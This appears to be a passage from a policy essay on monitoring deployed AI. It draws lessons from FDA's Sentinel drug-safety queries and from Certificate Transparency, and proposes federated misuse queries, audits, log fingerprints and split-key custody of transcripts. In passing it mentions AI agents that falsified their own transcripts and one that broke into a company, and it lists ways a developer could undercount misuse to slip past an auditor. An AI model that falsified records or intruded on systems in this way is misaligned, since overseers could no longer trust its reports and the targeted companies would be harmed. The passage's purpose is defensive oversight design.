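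FDA ran the query with several definitions of a new user. When it also counted people who had switched to dabigatran from warfarin, the number of dabigatran users rose to 22,356, their stomach and intestinal bleeds rose to 50, and their bleeding rate rose from 1.6 to 2.0 per 100,000 days. But in every version the dabigatran rate stayed between 1.4 and 2.0 and the warfarin rate between 3.4 and 3.7, so dabigatran's lower rate didn't depend on which definition FDA used. Chance is also unlikely to explain so large a gap.

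FDA (2012) announced the result that November. The following March, Journal Watch (2013) quoted the agency's researchers, who called the large number of bleeding reports "a salient example of stimulated reporting", meaning that attention to a new drug had led more people to report its side effects.

### How a later study revised the answer

Critics pointed out that randomised trials had found the opposite for stomach and intestinal bleeding. These trials assign drugs by chance, so the two groups of patients should be alike. The NHS's *A Comparison of Results of the US Food and Drug Administration's Mini-Sentinel* summarises an analysis that pooled such trials and found that the risk of such bleeding was 41% higher on dabigatran than on warfarin.

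Insurers' records come from ordinary care, where doctors choose the drug. Suppose they mostly gave the new drug to healthier patients. In this invented example, dabigatran causes 20% more bleeding in healthy and frail patients alike:

| | Dabigatran | Warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds per 100,000 days, healthy patients | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Bleeds per 100,000 days, frail patients | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Share of treatment days from healthy patients | 90% | 35% |
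| Bleeds per 100,000 days, everyone | 1.7 | 3.6 |

Anyone who saw only the bottom row would think dabigatran was the much safer drug. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since a hundred insurers with this prescribing pattern would produce the same misleading total. The FDA's query broke its results down by age, sex and year, but it did not allow the agency to adjust rigorously for all the differences between the two groups.

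FDA (2014) then studied more than 134,000 patients of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. It compared matched groups of new users and adjusted for many differences between them. Stomach and intestinal bleeding was 28% more common on dabigatran, while brain bleeding was 66% less common. Strokes caused by clots were also less common, as were deaths. The agency left its recommendations for the drug unchanged.

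Converting the Medicare figures to bleeds per 100,000 days shows where the two studies disagree:

| | Dabigatran | Warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| Stomach and intestinal bleeds, Mini-Sentinel | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Stomach and intestinal bleeds, Medicare | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| Brain bleeds, Mini-Sentinel | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Brain bleeds, Medicare | 0.9 | 2.6 |

The rates of brain bleeding are nearly identical in the two studies, but the rate of stomach and intestinal bleeding on dabigatran is about six times as high in the Medicare study as in the earlier query. FDA suggested that age might explain the difference, because dabigatran's added gastrointestinal risk rises with age and everyone in the Medicare study was at least 65, compared with 64% of the dabigatran users in the earlier query. Age may be part of the explanation, but an older group would normally have more brain bleeds as well, so the studies may also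 have differed in which stomach and intestinal bleeds were counted. FDA said it was still investigating.

The correction came from records that the federal government holds centrally, which let researchers compare individual patients in detail. Federated systems can do some of this too, if each partner matches similar patients on its own computers before it counts anything. A 2017 Sentinel study led by Alan Go took roughly this approach. It found fewer brain bleeds on dabigatran and about the same amount of gastrointestinal bleeding on the two drugs, so even careful studies disagree. Other federated systems also need to make the adjustment part of the query, because it is very hard to add once only totals are left.

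### Why the two systems turned out differently

The NSA and the FDA both sent questions to companies that kept their own records. The FDA received a few tables of totals, which would be of little use to a thief or a curious official, while the NSA received hundreds of millions of records about identifiable people. The NSA could hardly have worked from totals, because someone tracing a terrorist's contacts needs to know who they are. Sentinel is therefore a good model for measuring how common a problem is, but a poor one for finding the people responsible.

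Sentinel and the NSA also checked incoming data differently. Sentinel's centre tests a batch before anyone relies on it, and a faulty batch can be repaired at its source and run again. The NSA discovered its problem after the unauthorised records had mixed with about two years of others. If the phone companies had labelled each record with the order that justified sending it, and the NSA had rejected any record without a valid label, it might have been able to delete only the unauthorised ones.

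Secrecy made the NSA's mistakes harder to correct. The FDA published the settings of its dabigatran query alongside the totals, so doctors who had never worked with the system could compare the results with the trials and explain what was wrong. Nobody outside the government could check a phone records query this way. Intelligence agencies need to hide whom they are investigating, but the NSA could have published the number of unauthorised records, or the type of fault, without warning any suspect.

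The insurers and phone companies that held the data also had different reasons to be careful. A health insurer doesn't make either blood thinner, and it pays the hospital bill when a member bleeds, so it has little to gain from hiding the bleeds. A phone company risked defying a court order if it sent the NSA too little, but if it sent too much, it harmed mainly its customers, who would probably never know. Unsurprisingly, the errors that came to light were cases of sending too much.

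AI developers differ from both because when a regulator asks a developer how often people misuse its model, the answer reflects on the developer. It is as if the FDA had asked the maker of dabigatran to count bleeds among patients taking the drug.

### A query about misuse at three AI developers

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) lists data that governments could start requesting from AI companies, including the number of users, use by industry and region, minutes of downtime, how often models use tools such as web browsers, and misuse statistics such as refused requests and closed accounts. Many of these would be totals, similar to those that British payment companies already send to the UK's statistics office. Stein and colleagues think voluntary requests are a flexible way to begin, but warn that the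 companies on the best terms with a government may share the most. Laws that require answers would also cover companies with weaker ties to the government.

They also identify two drawbacks of misuse statistics. The figures could help attackers, and a company that must report the misuse it detects has a reason to detect less. A federated query could reduce both problems if the regulator, not the developer, decided what to count.

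Suppose a regulator asks developers A, B and C how often people sought help with breaking into computers in October. They agree to count "account-days", so someone who sends 500 such prompts in one afternoon counts once. All three convert their logs to a common format and run the same classifier, a fixed version of a freely downloadable model with fixed instructions. If each developer used its own classifier, the one with the least sensitive software would appear to have the best-behaved users. They return these totals:

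| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account-days in October | 400 million | 100 million | 20 million | 520 million |
| Days with an attempt | 12,000 | 9,000 | 300 | 21,300 |
| Attempts per million account-days | 30 | 90 | 15 | 41 |
| Attempts the model refused | 10,800 | 6,300 | 270 | 17,370 |

B might appear to have three times A's problem because it sells mostly to programmers, some of whom test their own employers' security, just as dabigatran might have gone mostly to healthier patients. The regulator should ask for separate figures for consumers, businesses and security firms before it draws any conclusion. The difference in refusals looks more urgent, because B's model complied with 2,700 attempts and A's with 1,200, although A is four times as large.

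The regulator also asks what the attackers were targeting. C finds 200 attempts on company networks, 94 on personal accounts and 6 on hospitals. Six account-days could all belong to one person, whom a colleague might recognise, so the rules require developers to withhold any number below 10. But the regulator could still work out the 6 by subtracting 200 and 94 from the total of 300, so C would have to withhold a second number or round them all.

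Withholding small numbers also hides rare dangers, as it does in Anthropic's Clio. If A found 8 attempts on hospitals, B found 7 and C found 6, each would withhold its number and the regulator would never learn that there had been 21. The developers could avoid this by masking their answers. Each pair secretly agrees on a number, which one of them adds to its answer and the other subtracts. If A and B choose 40, A and C choose 22, and B and C choose 15, the regulator receives:

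- from A, 8 + 40 + 22 = 70
- from B, 7 − 40 + 15 = −18
- from C, 6 − 22 − 15 = −31

The sum is 21 because the masks cancel out. With much larger random masks, no single answer would reveal anything. Masking also prevents the regulator from telling which developer has the problem, so it suits small and sensitive categories better than the main table.

Someone also needs to check the regulator's queries. The same software could count how many people in one town had asked about organising a strike. Running it twice, with one customer left out the second time, would expose that customer's figures. Developers should be able to challenge an improper query in court, and the regulator should publish every query it sends, as the FDA did with dabigatran. Publishing after a short delay would keep attackers from learning what the regulator was looking for.

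### How a developer could undercount, and what would catch it

Developer A could lower its total of 12,000 without changing any number in the table. It might delete some logs before the query ran, or leave out a product by calling it experimental. It might have zero data retention agreements with the customers most likely to attack someone. Or it could give the classifier only the last message of each conversation, so that a request to "try the next password" looked harmless.

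An auditor could look for the classifier's mistakes by reading some of A's logs on A's own computers, and would find more by reading cases where the classifier was unsure than by picking logs at random. If the classifier had missed 6,000 attempts among 400 million account-days, a random thousand would almost certainly contain none of them. Suppose instead that the classifier scored 200,000 account-days just below the cut-off, and the auditor reads 1,000 of these and finds 30 real attempts. That implies about 6,000 in the whole group, give or take a couple of thousand. The auditor also reads 500 of the 12,000 attempts that A reported and finds that 450 are real, which implies 10,800. The better estimate is 16,800 attempts, or 42 per million account-days instead of the 30 that A reported.

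This only works on logs that A has kept and included. To detect missing logs, the auditor could open ordinary-looking accounts, use them to make harmless imitations of attempts, and later check whether the accounts appear in A's results. Every planted account should appear, because the query is supposed to cover every log, not just a sample.

If A omits a share *h* of its traffic and the auditor spreads *n* planted attempts evenly over all the traffic, the chance that none falls in the missing part is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. If A omits a tenth of its traffic, 20 planted attempts would miss the omission 12% of the time, and 200 would almost never miss it. If A omits a hundredth, even 200 would miss it 13% of the time. The auditor should therefore plant extra attempts in small products and, with the customers' permission, in the accounts of businesses that have special data agreements.

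Other records can expose an omission too. A bills its customers for the text they process, so the auditor can check whether the invoices match the 400 million account-days. Victims of real attacks may have their own logs, as Hugging Face did. If A regularly gave an outside body proofs of what its logs contained, it couldn't quietly delete or alter those logs just before a query.

An outside check can greatly change an official count. When the FBI searched messages that the US government had intercepted from foreigners abroad, it had to tell a secret court whenever its staff saw certain messages after a search that wasn't meant to find foreign intelligence. The office that oversees the intelligence agencies originally put the number of these reports for 2019 at one, then raised it to 91 after Justice Department reviews uncovered more cases (ODNI, 2020). Most of the 91 involved software that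 automatically displayed 100 characters of text around each search term, so running a search also meant seeing part of a private message. An auditor of AI queries should likewise test what the software displays and returns, rather than rely on the written description of the query.

The problem that Stein and colleagues raised remains, because a developer that expects criticism for a high count will be tempted to find less misuse. A regulator could weaken that temptation by publishing how many planted attempts each developer caught. Suppose one developer reports 12,000 attempts and catches 190 of 200 planted ones, while another reports 7,000 and catches 110. Dividing each count by the share caught gives about 12,600 for the first and 12,700 for the second. If the planted attempts were about as hard to spot as real ones, the two developers had almost the same amount of misuse, and the second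 one's count was lower because it missed more.

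## Website certificates recorded in several public logs

A system called Certificate Transparency already provides, for websites, the kind of outside proof that would stop an AI developer from quietly altering its logs. For more than a decade, the companies that vouch for websites have entered the certificates they issue in public logs run by several organisations, where anyone can look for mistakes.

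### The break-in at DigiNotar

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser must verify that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site sends a certificate, a small file that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. A company called a certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name. Browsers trust many authorities, and any of them can sign a certificate for any site, so an attacker needs to break into only one.

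In June 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. In *Black Tulip*, a report for the Dutch government, Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) found that the intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July. They identified 531 in total and warned that the list was incomplete. An attacker used one of the certificates to pose as Google and intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran.

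DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it missed the one for Google and kept the breach secret. According to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), DigiNotar acknowledged the breach only after someone in Iran saw a warning while trying to log in to Gmail and wrote about it on a forum. Google had no public list of DigiNotar's certificates where it could have found the false one sooner.

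DigiNotar's own records were little help because it kept most of its log files on servers that the intruder controlled, and the investigators found signs of tampering. They could use suspicious entries as clues, but they couldn't treat a lack of them as proof that nothing had happened. Since the investigators couldn't rule out more false certificates, industry standards required every certificate from the affected systems to be revoked, including the genuine ones.

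### Authorities, logs, monitors and browsers

Certificate Transparency supplies the missing public list. An authority usually records a certificate in this way:

1. The authority sends a draft of the certificate to several logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to add the entry within a set time.
3. The authority puts the receipts into the finished certificate.
4. The visitor's browser checks the receipts and rejects the certificate if there are too few.
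5. Monitors download new entries from the logs and tell website owners about certificates in their names.

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires receipts from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days, and from three for one that lasts longer. At least two of the receipts must come from logs run by different operators.

The log operators don't check whether a website's owner asked for a certificate, so a false one can enter the logs as easily as a real one. The owner is supposed to notice it, and is well placed to do so because, like the farmer waiting at the next gate in Valencia, the owner has the most to lose and knows what should be happening.

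### How a hash tree works

A public log can hold billions of certificates, so few people could reread it to check for changes. With a hash tree, the operator can use a handful of digests to prove that nothing has changed.

Suppose a log has eight entries. The operator computes a digest of each entry, then joins the digests in pairs and computes a digest of each pair, which leaves four. Repeating the pairing leaves two digests, then one, called the root. The operator signs and publishes the root.

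A website owner who wants to check that entry 3 is in the log needs three digests from the operator:

| The owner has | The operator supplies | Together they give |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of entry 3 | Digest of entry 4 | Digest of entries 3–4 |
| Digest of entries 3–4 | Digest of entries 1–2 | Digest of entries 1–4 |
| Digest of entries 1–4 | Digest of entries 5–8 | Root |

If the result matches the signed root, the entry is in the log. This is an inclusion proof. Changing one character of entry 3 would change every digest above it, including the root. Each time the log doubles in size, the proof needs one more digest, so a proof for a log of 2²⁰ entries, or about a million, needs 20 digests, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

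A consistency proof shows that an operator has added entries to a log without changing or removing old ones. Suppose the operator published a root when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The operator supplies the digest of entries 5–8. Anyone who kept the old root can combine it with this digest and should get the new root. If the operator had replaced entry 2 in the meantime, the combined result would not match the new root.

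Other sizes need a few more digests. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the technical specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives the example of a log that grows from three entries to seven, which needs four digests. Even a log of a million entries needs at most 21.

### Two histories of the same log

Both kinds of proof depend on everyone having the same root. A dishonest operator could keep two trees, and send victims' browsers data from one that contains a false certificate and monitors data from one that doesn't. Each tree could grow normally and pass every consistency check. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

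Comparing roots can expose the deception. If a browser and a monitor hold different roots for the same log at the same size, the operator's signatures on both prove the fault. To avoid detection, the operator would have to keep the two groups from ever comparing roots. Chrome's rule about separate operators also helps, because an attacker would need receipts from at least two of them.

Google does some of this checking itself. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes software that tests whether logs are available, include the certificates they should and have consistent trees. Engineers take turns handling the alerts and aim to respond within 24 hours.

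### What the logs revealed about Symantec

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, issued a draft certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Chrome had required authorities to log certificates of this type, which involve extra identity checks, since January, so Google found the draft in the logs. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) announced the discovery on 18 September in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*.

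After an investigation, Symantec reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, writes that Google found several more in the public logs with "a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for existing domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains, so its first count had covered less than 1% of the total. Symantec may have been careless rather than dishonest, but without the logs Google would have had little reason to doubt the first count.

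Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, searched the public logs and, by Symantec's account, found about 270 suspicious certificates from several authorities. The investigation that followed revealed that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight. *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (Google, 2017) set out a schedule for Chrome to stop accepting certificates from Symantec's old systems by October 2018. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, a rival authority.

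Auditors had already found some of the problems. According to *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list compiled by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, Symantec's 2015 audits recorded the improper test certificates, unauthorised employees who could issue certificates and a failure to review system logs. Mozilla did not object when it received the reports. Symantec says it acted promptly on the findings, and its audits for the second half of 2016 raised few objections. Authorities hire their own auditors, as AI developers will under the White House accord, whereas Ayer was independent and anyone could check his findings against the logs.

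### Certificates that nobody noticed

A public record is of little use if the people it concerns don't check it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission. Millions of devices use the service at that address, run by the internet company Cloudflare, to look up websites. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, when outsiders pointed them out.

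Cloudflare operates its own logs and sells a monitoring service. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits three failures. Its monitor did not send alerts about IP addresses, its staff received too many alerts to review by hand, and it had therefore not turned on alerts for all its domains. It also misjudged the first two reports from outsiders. Fina said the certificates were for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

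The discovery also involved some luck. Most software that uses Cloudflare's lookup service doesn't require receipts, so the certificates could have worked without appearing in a log.

Most website owners rely on other companies' monitors, because downloading the logs involves a lot of data. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, estimated that even a minimal set of logs added about five million records a day, or 28 gigabytes. They searched five monitors for all current certificates for the 1,000 most popular websites and combined the results into a list of about 382,000. The best monitor missed 12.6% of them and the worst missed 52.3%. Results were much better for a sample of less popular sites, ranked between 100,000 and 500,000, where the best monitor missed 0.1%.

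Ayer, who founded SSLMate, one of the five monitoring services, disputes the study's finding that his service missed 47.1%. In *Reliability of Monitors*, a discussion on a Google forum, Kimura (2023) asked what anyone had done about such findings. Ayer replied that the researchers had at first read only the first page of longer answers and had counted certificates that browsers would reject. He added that they couldn't name a single valid certificate that his service had missed. The researchers corrected some of this before publication, but Ayer says their method of matching drafts to finished certificates was still wrong.

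Ayer has a commercial interest, but his objections are specific enough that the 47.1% figure deserves little weight. They apply much less to the other four services. Later work also supports the general concern. In *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (2024), Sun, Lin and colleagues built "watchers", programs that send the same query to several monitors and compare the answers. In a 52-day trial in 2020, they found 14 potential faults in six monitors. One monitor treated capital and small letters as different, so a search for www.facebook.com would have missed a certificate for WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm.

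A watcher is a second monitor like those in the inspection game. It takes few resources to run because it only has to compare answers, but it can't find a certificate that every monitor has missed.

### Logs that failed and companies that choose them

The logs themselves also fail. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six cases the operator had signed a receipt for a certificate that never appeared in the log, and in four others the operator published inconsistent roots. Ayer attributes most of the failures to software design, two to cosmic rays and only one to a security breach.

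A cosmic ray can ruin a log by changing one bit of one digest. This probably happened to Yeti 2022, a DigiCert log. The operator had already signed a root that included the wrong digest, and nobody could construct an entry to match it. Correcting the digest would have changed the root, just as tampering would, so the error could not be repaired.

Another DigiCert log, Yeti 2025, suffered unrecoverable errors. Ibarra Lopez (2025) announced its retirement that July in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*. Losing one log does limited damage because, as DigiCert (2020) explained when it retired an earlier one, certificate authorities have to submit each certificate to several logs.

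Copies protect against accidents only if they don't all fail for the same reason. In 2025 Chrome began accepting logs with a new technical design, but at first it still required one receipt from a log of the old design. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, explains that the new software was relatively untested and several logs might have failed at once. Google's current policy no longer requires this. Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit certificate authority, planned to shut down its older logs on 28 February 2026, according to Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*.

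Google has also tightened the rules for authorities. They could previously leave a certificate out of the logs if they accepted that Chrome would reject it. DigiCert (2026) told customers that Chrome's rules would require authorities to log every certificate from 15 June 2026, and that it would log its own test certificates too.

Browser makers decide which logs to accept. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* states that Google may remove a log from Chrome "at any time, and for any reason". Apple keeps a separate list. In *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*, Ayer describes certificates that relied on two new DigiCert logs. Chrome already accepted these logs but Apple did not, so the certificates failed on Apple's devices.

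Google is especially powerful because it makes the browser, operates logs and supervises the logs that others run. Until 2022, Chrome also required one receipt from a Google log. Hardenize's *Chrome removes one Google log requirement from CT policy* welcomed the end of that rule but warned that the system needed more operators. In a talk in October 2025, Acer named eight: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Geomys, Google, IPng Networks, Let's Encrypt, Sectigo and TrustAsia. Most of them also issue certificates, so they help keep the records that others use to judge them.

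Several organisations hold the records, but a few browser makers enforce the rules. This concentration makes the system effective, because a certificate that Chrome rejects is nearly useless to a public website. A browser maker could also be lenient with a business partner, but anyone can read the logs, so other browser makers and researchers could see the evidence and object.

### Fingerprints of AI logs

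Laurie and colleagues point out that the method could record any digital data. AI developers couldn't publish their users' conversations the way authorities publish certificates, but they could deposit fingerprints, or digests, of their logs. Federal agencies already advise developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, and fingerprints would let outsiders check those logs.

Suppose that every hour a developer builds a hash tree from the transcripts it has just recorded. It sends the root and the number of transcripts, but not the transcripts themselves, to three custodians, perhaps a regulator, a university and a civil liberties group. The custodians sign, date and compare what they receive, so the developer can't give them different histories without being detected.

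Six months later, an investigator asks for the transcript of an agent that broke into a company. The developer provides the transcript and an inclusion proof, which contains 20 digests if a million transcripts were deposited that hour. If anyone has changed a word since the deposit, the proof will fail. The investigators at OpenAI had no comparable way to check that the transcripts they received in August were the ones the company had recorded in July.

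The developer should add a long random number to each transcript before computing its digest. Otherwise, someone who had the digest of a short conversation could check guesses at the text against it. The random number also makes it easier to delete a conversation when a user asks, because the developer can erase the text and the number but keep the digest, so that the proofs for other transcripts still work.

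Like a digital signature, a fingerprint can't show that a transcript was true or complete when the developer sealed it. If an agent had already falsified its transcript, as some did in July, the proof would show only that nobody had changed the falsified version since. If the developer had never recorded a conversation, there would be nothing to prove. Hourly deposits leave less time for tampering than monthly ones but don't remove either problem.

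Certificate Transparency deals with missing entries by making unrecorded certificates useless, but a chatbot's answer is just as useful without a receipt. An airline could refuse bookings from AI agents that didn't present a receipt, but that wouldn't stop an agent from breaking into the airline's computers. Developers could also give receipts to users, who could later check that their own conversations were in the log. That would expose some omissions in public products, but not in internal tests such as ExploitGym, which have no outside users.

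A website owner can recognise a false certificate by reading it, but custodians who hold only fingerprints of usage logs also can't spot a dangerous conversation. To find one, someone has to query the full logs or inspect them on the developer's computers.

### Splitting the key to a sealed copy

If the developer deletes a transcript, it can't be recovered from its fingerprint. Outside custodians would need their own copies, which they could leak. One solution is to give each custodian an encrypted copy and split the key so that no single custodian can read the transcripts.

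In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among custodians. Its simplest form uses a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer picks another number at random, such as 4, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 4*x*. The three custodians receive the points at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, where *y* is 11, 15 and 19. Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. A single custodian can't find the key, because lines through one point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that the size of one share reveals nothing about the key.

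A developer could sabotage the arrangement by handing out shares that don't work. The custodians should therefore occasionally choose a sealed log at random and test that it opens. Each log should have its own key, so that opening one for an investigation doesn't open the rest.

The benefit depends on how likely custodians are to fail. Suppose the developer has deleted its own copy and the three custodians fail independently. Each has a 10% chance of being corrupt and refusing to cooperate, and a 5% chance of leaking what it holds.

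| Arrangement | Chance that the log is suppressed | Chance that the log leaks |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 10% | 5% |
| Three full copies | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Three shares, any two unlock the log | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Three shares, all needed to unlock it | 27.1% | 0.01% |

With full copies, suppression requires every custodian to be corrupt, but a single leak exposes the log. When any two shares are enough, it takes two corrupt custodians to suppress the log and two leaks to expose it:

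- Suppression: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028
- Leak: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

This reduces the risks of both suppression and leaks compared with a single full copy. Three full copies are safer against suppression, but they leak about 20 times as often. Requiring all three shares nearly eliminates leaks but lets any custodian block an investigation, so it would suit only records that are more dangerous to expose than to lose.

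The calculation changes if the custodians are not independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one authority, such as a government, forces all three to suppress the log. The risk for full copies rises from 0.1% to about 5.1%, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051. Adding seven more custodians under the same government would leave the risk at about 5%. Moving one of the original three beyond that government's reach would cut it to about 0.6%.

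If the log is split into shares among three custodians, and any two shares are enough to read it, moving one custodian out of the government's reach would leave the risk of suppression at about 7.7%, because the government could still silence the other two. Moving two out of reach would lower the risk to about 3.6%. The same government might instead force custodians to reveal the log, and if it controlled any two of them, it could read everything.

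The custodians' independence matters more than their number. Chrome counts operators as well as logs because two logs run by DigiCert could both fail if DigiCert did. A rule for AI logs would also have to consider which governments can give the custodians orders, who pays them and whether they all use the same software.
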